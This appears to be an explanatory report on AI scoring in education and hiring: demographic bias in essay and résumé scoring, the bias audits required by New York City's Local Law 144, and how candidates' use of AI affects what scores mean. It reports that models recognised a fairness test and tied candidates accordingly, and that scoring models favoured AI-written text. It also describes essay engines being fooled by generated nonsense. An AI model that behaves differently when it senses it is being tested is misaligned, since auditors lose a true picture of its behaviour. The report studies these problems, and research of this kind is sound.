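But a checklist can narrow what the test measures. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* describes a study by Luordo and colleagues in which GPT-4 marked 96 students' cardiology reports. Its agreement with experts was good, at 0.77, but it scored about 3.5 points lower on average because it applied the checklist literally, without allowing for different wording or implied findings. Examiners could add more acceptable phrases to the checklist, but no list could cover every good way to reassure a frightened patient. *Trustworthy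 AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* warns that automated scoring can overvalue whatever is easy to detect.

Adding up points may be the wrong way to score checkable steps that affect safety. In the virtual-reality emergency, the child is allergic to penicillin, and only the carer can tell the student. An exam board could make asking about allergies compulsory, so that a student who never asks fails the station whatever their total. The board would then need to know how often the engine gets that item wrong, because high average accuracy across the checklist would not be enough.

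## Are some groups scored lower than their work deserves?

A scoring engine can agree well with human raters overall and still score one group unfairly, because errors on a small group barely change the overall agreement. Comparing groups' average scores doesn't show whether this has happened. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* studied an engine using TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays from an English test. Human raters had put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the highest of three bands, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays. The German speakers may have written better English. The raters may also have preferred their style, and an engine could reproduce that preference or introduce another. Impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, can't distinguish between these explanations either.

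### Separating bias from real differences

The simplest check is to compare engine and human scores within each group. Suppose humans give group A an average of 4.0 and group B 3.5, while the engine gives them 3.8 and 3.0. The gap between the groups is 0.5 points in the human scores and 0.8 in the engine's, so the engine added 0.3. This check treats the human scores as correct, so it can't show whether group B's work deserved the 0.5-point gap without an independent measure of writing.

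Another method is to match people on ability. If equally able people from different groups get different scores, testing specialists call it differential functioning. Researchers usually match on a human score, and the noise in that score can create the appearance of bias. The best estimate of a student's true score lies between the human score and the average for the student's group:

expected true score = group average + reliability × (human score − group average)

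Suppose reliability is 0.75, the group averages are 3.8 and 3.0, and a human gives one student from each group a 3.5. The students' expected true scores are 3.575 and 3.375. Among students with the same human score, a perfect engine would therefore score the higher-performing group 0.2 points above the other on average.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only an identity cue, such as the name on a résumé, and scoring both versions. Any consistent difference in scores must then come from the cue. But because both versions use the same language, the experiment can't detect a penalty for dialect or for errors typical of second-language writers, so an engine that ignores names could still score some groups unfairly.

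### How bias gets into a score

An engine can learn bias from human scores. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ch'ng and Chua, 2026) cites evidence that pupils' ethnicity, gender and social background often influence teachers' grades. It also describes a 2024 study in which a fine-tuned model magnified small biases in human scores. Hiding students' names from the raters would help only partly, because raters can also react to the writing itself.

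Speech recognition errors can affect some groups more than others. Suppose the software gets 5% of words wrong in one accent and 20% in another. The transcript of a 200-word answer would have 10 wrong words for the first speaker and 40 for the second, who would seem less coherent as a result. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue on behalf of a deaf job applicant raises a similar concern. An employer could test for this problem by scoring each answer twice, once from the software's transcript and once from a careful human one. If the score gap between groups shrinks with the human transcripts, speech recognition errors caused that part of the gap.

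A model might also infer a writer's gender or language background from the text. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and score the essay. It declined to guess gender for about 92% of the essays. It almost always guessed language background, and was right 82% of the time on average.

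Always guessing "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six essay topics, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o did better only on the topic with the most non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time and always guessing "native" would have been right 75% of the time.

When GPT-4o correctly identified writers' language background, its average scoring error was about 0.2 points larger for non-native than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. When it didn't, the errors were almost equal. Yang and colleagues link the bias to the model's ability to recognise writers' language background, but the model didn't have its guess when it scored the essays. An essay full of typical second-language errors is easier to identify as non-native and may also be harder to score, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o penalised writers for being non-native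 speakers. Gender made little difference.

Giving a scoring model information about the writer can make its scores worse. Ch'ng and Chua trained one model on essays alone and another on the same essays plus details such as race, disability and family income. With the added details, agreement with human scores (QWK) fell from 0.727 to 0.656, and the model passed 12 of 19 fairness tests instead of 15. The second model tended to inflate disadvantaged students' scores.

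Telling a model about an essay's writer can also change its written feedback. Researchers asked four older models to comment on 600 eighth-grade essays, with and without details about the writer (Education Week, 2026). The models gave more praise to essays labelled as the work of Black students and corrected the English more in those labelled as the work of Hispanic students, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*. A student who gets praise where others get criticism may learn less, even if the score is the same.

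### English learners

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared Project Essay Grade (PEG) with three prompted models on 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders, about 40% of them English learners. PEG dates from 1966 and now combines more than 800 language features with deep learning. Human raters scored each essay, on either national parks or crabs, from 6 to 30. All four systems agreed less well with the human raters on English learners' essays than on other students' essays. The table gives the agreement (QWK) for each group.

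| | Other students | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 |

QWK can be lower for a group simply because that group's scores vary less, so the researchers also examined the errors themselves. PEG's total scores were off by about 0.7 points more for English learners, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the human score. The prompted models' errors were no larger for English learners overall, but after the same adjustment, English-learner status explained about 1% to 1.6% of the variation in error.

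Huang and Wilson conclude that subtle biases remain in the prompted models. But their measures mostly capture the size of an error and ignore its direction, so they can't show whether English learners' scores were too low. Before the adjustment, the prompted models' errors were, if anything, slightly smaller for English learners.

The direction of the difference is clearer in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), in which open-weight models scored 6,482 essays by English learners on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar and conventions about one point lower than human raters did, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the human raters were more forgiving of mistakes when the meaning was clear. The raters may also have expected less of people still learning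 English, whereas the models' prompts didn't mention that the writers were learners.

This harshness could put English learners at a disadvantage in a test that everyone takes, but the study had no comparison group to test this. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating each offset from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. That would correct the average score but wouldn't close a gap between groups, because adding a point to everyone's grammar score leaves the gap unchanged.

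The TOEFL11 study did compare groups, using a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned for the study on 480 other essays. Among essays that human raters had put in the same band, the model scored writers from four European-language backgrounds 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than writers from three East Asian ones. It moved 52% of the European-language essays in the lowest band to a higher one, compared with 34% of the East Asian-language essays. The mix of languages in the training data didn't explain this. The training set contained similar numbers of essays by Korean and Spanish speakers, yet the model scored the Korean speakers low for their band and the Spanish speakers high.

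The matching problem probably explains at least part of the gap. A group with a larger share of its essays in the top band should also have better essays within each band. Across the 11 languages, the rank correlation between a group's offset and its share of top-band essays is about 0.96. Hindi speakers, with 58% of their essays in the top band, scored high for their band, and Arabic speakers, with 18%, scored low, so the pattern isn't specific to Europe and East Asia. But an engine that penalised features of weaker groups' English could produce the same pattern. The collection gives only bands, not exact human scores, so it can't show how much of the offset is bias.

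Some studies have found little or no bias. Wilkens and colleagues found no overall gender or language bias in their engine for scoring a French test. They found a small language effect only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly, where the reference scores are least trustworthy. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4's scoring didn't differ significantly by gender or first language.

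### Asian American students and GPT-4o

In 2024, two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than human raters did on a six-point scale, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. Asian American students still had the highest average, so comparing average scores alone would not have shown the extra penalty.

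GPT-4o rarely gives high scores, which may explain the difference. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. The human average was 4.3 for Asian Americans and 3.7 for all students, a gap of 0.6, while GPT-4o's averages were 3.2 and 2.8, a gap of 0.4. A model that shrank every difference between essays by a third, whoever wrote them, would narrow the gap by the same amount. Comparing students with the same human score would help to test this. An unbiased model should score Asian Americans slightly higher in that comparison, because their average human score is higher, so a lower score would be good evidence of bias.

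Older engines sometimes scored groups too high. A 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater gave inflated scores to TOEFL essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some had memorised well-built paragraphs that human raters recognised as off topic. A fairness result for one engine is therefore weak evidence about another.

No direct retest on a 2026 model seems to have appeared. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* found minimal demographic bias when ChatGPT was given sample essays, though its scores clustered near the average. For engines that learn from scored essays, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) found in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* that adding AI-written essays to the training data could reduce large gaps between human and machine scores for some groups.

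### Names on job applications

Researchers have long measured human bias in hiring by sending employers matched applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between employers and occupations reduced the gap to 1.6 points.

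*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, and decided whether each candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total, so GPT-3.5 was about as biased as the employers.

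Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also point out that favouring Black applicants or women is still unequal treatment.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the estimated gap in shortlisting between Black- and White-named applicants was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out a gap as large as the one found among employers. This is good evidence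 that these models respond less to names than human recruiters do, although the hiring test used only 12 basic profiles.

When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank one résumé under four different names, the models tied the candidates every time, and in 89% of cases they later described the task as a test of fairness or bias. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. This test could easily mislead an employer, because it reveals almost nothing about how the models rank real applicants, who differ in many ways. To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the candidates' qualifications. Being listed first then raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places out of four, an effect at least as large as any they found for race.

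A tool could shortlist women fairly and still recommend paying them less, so it also matters which decision a researcher tests. Keita and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

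More realistic prompts can also bring out bias that a simple test misses. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once researchers added realistic details about the hiring task. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Disability, dialect and accent

There is less evidence on disability. In a 2024 experiment that Keita and colleagues describe, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included disability-related awards, although an award would normally help an applicant. Instructions about fairness reduced the effect. Human employers also discriminate against disabled applicants, at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, according to a review of experiments from 2005 to 2020.

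Dialect can affect a model's judgement even when names don't. Another 2024 study found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Fairness instructions hid the bias without removing it.

These experiments used written text, so they don't show how an interview engine scores someone with a strong accent or a stammer. A fair test would compare the scores of speakers with different accents who record the same answers. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, AI scoring produced more diverse shortlists, which could mean that the recruiters were biased against women and minority applicants or that the AI favoured them. Only data on how well people from each group later did the job could show which.

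## What do bias audits of hiring tools measure and miss?

A bias audit compares a hiring tool's outcomes across demographic groups, and an outside party usually does the calculations. The best-known legal requirement is the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023.

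### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if this output "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives an AI interview score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, but one that weights all three equally doesn't. Applicants rarely know the weights, so they usually can't tell whether an employer should have had its tool audited.

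A tool used only for early screening still needs an audit, even if people make the final decision. Software that only transcribes interviews doesn't need one, although speech recognition errors can lower some groups' scores. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also exempts software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply.

The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor that supplies it. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is legally responsible for making sure it happens. Before using the tool, the employer has to publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group.

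An employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's jobs page is enough. DCWP's rule doesn't oblige the employer to provide another selection process if an applicant requests one, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the protection when it describes a right to "opt out" by making such a request.

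The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for thirty days could therefore be fined up to $44,000, a small sum for a large company.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

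Suppose 60 of 100 applicants pass in group A and 42 of 100 pass in group B. Group B's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Group B would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.8.

DCWP based its calculation on the same guidelines, but New York's rules set no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws. An employer that says its tool "passed" a bias audit usually means that the ratios were at least 0.8.

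The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. An 18-point gap in pass rates gives a ratio of 0.80 if the rates are 90% and 72%, but 0.10 if they are 20% and 2%. A high ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If 98% of group A and 90% of group B pass, the ratio is 0.92, yet applicants from group B are five times as likely to be rejected.

Auditors have to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can show problems that the broader categories hide. In DCWP's invented example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women.

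### Continuous scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how many people to interview. For these tools, auditors replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25. An auditor could report results at the employer's actual cut score, but the rules don't require it for a tool that only gives scores.

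### Small groups and pooled data

With few applicants, the ratio can change a lot by chance. In the culture-fit example, one group consists of four men, three of whom score above the median. Their scoring rate of 75% ties for the highest, so their ratio is 1.00. If one more had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

Even with 100 applicants per group, the ratio is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.70 in the first example runs from about 0.53 to 0.93, so the tool's long-run ratio could be above or below 0.8. Comparing every group with the most-selected one also tends to make the other groups' ratios look too low, because when there are 14 combinations of sex and race, the highest selection rate is often high partly by chance.

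DCWP lets auditors leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish its numbers. A percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small for a reliable estimate. In the culture-fit example, a group of four is 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include it. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a fairly precise estimate.

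Pooling data from several employers produces larger groups, but the result may not describe any one employer. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.70 pools its data with a larger one, where 450 of 900 applicants in each group pass. In the pooled data, 510 of 1,000 applicants pass in group A and 492 of 1,000 in group B, so the ratio rises to 0.96. The first employer may publish that figure as long as it gave the auditor its own data, even if it has enough data for a separate audit. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data.

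The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither of them:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Bank | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.35 |

Each employer passes both groups at the same rate. The pooled ratio is low only because most of group B applied to the bank, which rejects most applicants.

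Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it. Auditors must report how many applicants didn't state it, but if those applicants differ from the others, the ratios will be misleading. If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data. DCWP requires an explanation of where the test data came from but sets no other standards for it.

### Why a coin toss can pass

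An impact ratio gives no information about validity, because it is calculated only from applicants' groups and results. If an employer tossed a coin for each applicant, with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, about half of each group would pass and the ratio would almost certainly be above 0.8. This would be an excellent audit result, even though coin tosses are useless for finding good employees.

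With only 20 applicants in each group, the same coin toss would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 46% of the time, so an impartial procedure can fail by chance.

An accurate test can fail too. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B can do the job, perhaps because fewer people in group B had access to training. A perfect test would pass exactly those people and have a ratio of 0.70. A test that passed 51 people from each group would have a ratio of 1.00, but it would reject at least nine capable applicants from group A and pass at least nine from group B who couldn't do the job.

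A low ratio is still a good reason to investigate. The tool may be measuring something irrelevant to the job, such as accent, or another test may predict performance equally well with a smaller gap. To find out, the employer needs validity evidence, such as data on how well people later do the job.

### Few employers have published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers were complying with the law. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law's narrow definition. The researchers called this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

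Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers have a reason not to publish bad results, since rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination case. An employer with a low ratio could stop using the tool, or give its score less weight and conclude that the law no longer applies. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the tools other employers use.

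In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

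DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted results. All 32 had already published an audit, so the comparison shows that DCWP missed faults in existing audits, but not how many employers had illegally failed to get one.

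In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But two complaints are poor evidence that employers obey the law, because an applicant who never gets a notice may not know there is anything to complain about. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve complaint handling and its reviews of audits, but declined to look for violations without a complaint or to study why it received so few.

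Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that DCWP has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the agency's recent initiatives, however, concern prices and subscriptions. A city council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP to take complaints and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city government employees, including in hiring, but leaves the audit rules unchanged.

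### The case for audits, and what critics would add

Even a limited audit makes public some information that employers would otherwise keep private. Employers in New York can't legally use a covered tool without an audit, so vendors that want to sell there have a reason to collect data on group outcomes and fix large gaps before customers have to publish them. The calculation takes little work, and it can reveal a gap without proof that the employer intended to discriminate. These benefits depend on enforcement and on someone reading the results.

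Critics have long objected that the law leaves out age and disability. Its categories come from a federal form on which employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, raised the omission in Fortune (2021) before the law took effect. Auditors could calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 40 fairly easily. Disability is harder, because many applicants don't disclose it and a tool that works for a wheelchair user may not work for someone who stammers. Testing the tool with people who have particular disabilities would probably reveal more than a single ratio for all disabled applicants.

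Auditors may also never examine the tool itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study, notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate all the required ratios from a spreadsheet of applicants' groups and results. But an auditor who does only this can't say what caused a difference between groups, or whether the vendor has changed the model since the data were collected.

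The independence rules also leave a conflict of interest. Vendors and employers can choose and pay their auditors, and DCWP doesn't approve auditors in advance. An auditor who wants repeat business has little reason to question a client's choice of data, and that choice can matter more than the calculations. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors or rechecking a random sample of audits against the original data.

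Auditors have also criticised the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified problems with its data requirements, the range of groups it covers and the impact ratio. They drew on audits published by employers and on their own work building compliance software. Their company, Eticas.ai, audits AI systems, so it could benefit from broader requirements.

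An audit would show more if it included evidence of validity. An employer could publish each tool's impact ratios alongside the correlation between its scores and job performance, with a confidence interval and the kind of job studied. A tool that picked candidates by coin toss would then be easy to recognise, because its correlation would be about zero. Smaller employers would probably need vendors to combine results from similar jobs. An overall correlation would still not show whether the scores predict performance equally well for every group. Testing that would require enough hires from each group to compare.

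## What does a score mean when candidates use AI too?

Evidence that a score is valid comes from people who have already taken the test, so it can go out of date when later candidates produce their answers in a different way. Suppose an employer found in 2022 that its interview scores predicted job performance. If many candidates now read out answers that a language model wrote, the finding may not hold for them, even if the questions and the scoring engine have not changed.

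### Fooling engines before language models

Candidates could exploit scoring engines long before chatbots existed. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) used an ETS experiment in tricking e-rater to describe how the engine could fail as the only marker in a high-stakes test. A short follow-up chapter, *Stumping e-rater* (2014), reports that ETS then added flags to later versions to identify essays written to trick the engine.

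Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested scoring engines with the BABEL generator, a program that writes grammatical nonsense. One of its essays scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile, according to a 2014 opinion piece in Education Week. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reports high scores from every engine tested, including e-rater. He also describes a company that wanted the right to review any research on its engine and to remove its name before publication. Conditions like these make it hard for outsiders to find weaknesses.

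*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a check that ETS researchers developed in response to flag BABEL essays. The researchers see it as part of a continuing process in which developers test each new trick as it comes to light. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman answered that the check "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could run BABEL during an exam. The program was meant to show that a student could add the features an engine counts to any essay, however incoherent, and detecting BABEL's output doesn't change which features raise the score.

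Language models make this kind of defence much weaker. Their essays are coherent and on topic, so a check for nonsense finds nothing, and a human reader may not notice anything odd either.

### Do written applications still show ability?

Tailoring a job application to the advertisement used to take time, which made it what economists call a costly signal. If good candidates find the work easier or more worthwhile, employers can learn something from who has done it. A language model removes most of that work.

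In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. They had a language model grade how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and used click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on average.

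Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, for jobs with bids between $30 and $250. By 2024, it helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, those whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among those hired afterwards, there was no detectable relationship, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out one as strong as before.

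The proposals' tailoring scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected effort in the same way. Among people who used the platform's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer on their proposals sent less tailored ones. Time spent still predicted a successful job almost as well as it had before ChatGPT, but employers couldn't see how long applicants had spent.

Galdin and Silbert also simulate a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. They estimate that employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are widely quoted, but in the real market employers still gave tailored proposals some weight, and many other things changed at the same time.

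A 2023 experiment suggests the loss can be small. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright had 343 people write job applications or pitches for a new business, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't. Experienced evaluators, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%.

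The evaluators were poor at this task even without ChatGPT. Across the whole experiment, they gave 36% of the experts' texts and 32% of the non-experts' texts a probability above 60% of being written by an expert. Their average squared error was about 0.30 with or without ChatGPT, before adjusting for differences between writers and evaluators, while answering "50%" every time would have given an error of 0.25. ChatGPT couldn't remove much information about expertise from the texts because they contained little to begin with.

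The effect of AI also depends on whom it helps most. Suppose experts' letters average 8 out of 10 and non-experts' letters average 5. If AI adds one point to experts' letters and three to non-experts', the gap shrinks from three points to one, and employers find it harder to tell the groups apart. If AI adds two points to experts' letters and none to non-experts', the gap grows to five. In the experiment, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more overall, but among writers from non-English-speaking countries it helped experts more, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately.

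### Live help in remote interviews

Apps such as Cluely and Interview Coder show a candidate suggested answers during a video call. According to Built In, a technology careers site, their makers claim that other people in the meeting can't detect the apps, even when the candidate shares a screen. One recruiter reportedly asked an interviewee to close their eyes while answering.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many candidates use AI help. *The State of Hiring Fraud 2026* (2026), from the careers blog The Interview Guys, has the most alarming one, reporting that 38.5% of candidates were flagged for AI cheating in 19,368 live interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. The data appear to come from the company Fabric, whose guide *AI in Recruitment* calls detection "essential" for employers who hire many junior technical staff. A flag also doesn't confirm cheating. If the software catches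 90% of cheats, a flag rate of 38.5% means that about 41% of candidates cheated if the software wrongly flags 2% of honest candidates, but only about 10% if it wrongly flags 33%.

Fabric also reports that 59% of hiring managers suspect candidates of using AI in live assessments, and SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, repeats the figure. It measures suspicion, which one memorable case could cause.

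Surveys of candidates have the opposite weakness, because people may not admit to cheating. The National CIO Review's *Nearly Half of Job Seekers Use AI, Only Few Trust It* reports research by the consultancy Gartner in which 39% of applicants said in late 2024 that they had used AI for application materials or assessment answers. That figure combines polishing a CV, which many employers accept, with getting answers to a test, which few accept. Another 6% admitted to interview fraud, such as having someone else take their place, but that isn't the same as getting live help from AI.

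Alan Redman, chief science officer at the assessment company Clevry, told ace.media that most data suggest cheating is "relatively low" and far rarer than people assume. Clevry benefits if employers trust assessments, while distrust benefits companies that promote detection. Cheating rates probably vary a lot between a remote coding test and a conversation about past jobs.

### Scoring models that prefer AI-written text

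When AI also does the scoring, a candidate's choice of writing tool can affect the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were common. They had several models write a new summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger.

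The larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality. The 82-point gap means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. The models often chose their own summaries even when human judges preferred the human-written ones, though there were only 18 judges.

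This comparison can't show whether a model favours its own writing or AI writing in general, because the only AI-written summary it was given was its own. When the researchers compared summaries from two models, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's. When human judgements were used to measure quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model. The stronger finding is therefore that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, preferred AI-written text to human text.

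The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each pool, five human-written résumés and five AI-written résumés for the same candidates competed for four interviews. The AI-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote a summary reduced Llama 3.3's gap from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. A majority vote with two much smaller models cut GPT-4o's gap to 30. But adding two coin tosses to the vote would also halve any gap, because a quarter of the time both tosses would go against the main model and reverse its choice. An employer would need to check that the smaller models can recognise a good candidate and aren't just adding noise.

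*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and the case where every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below it. When the scoring models also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points.

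Some models still scored their own letters higher when given the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favour its own. Measurable features, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, explained almost as much of the variation as which model wrote it. The scoring models may therefore reward a style that some models use more, without recognising their own text.

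To see whether such small differences matter, Pagan and colleagues gave all the stronger candidates letters from one model and all the weaker candidates letters from another. When everyone used the same model, ordinary noise in the scoring pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. In the worst pairing, the mismatch pushed out another 1.8, about as many as the noise did.

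Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms poorer applicants, who can't pay for the favoured models and have to run a small one on a laptop. That seems overstated, since many people without a subscription use free online chatbots. People who write their own letters could be at a larger disadvantage, but the study included no human-written letters.

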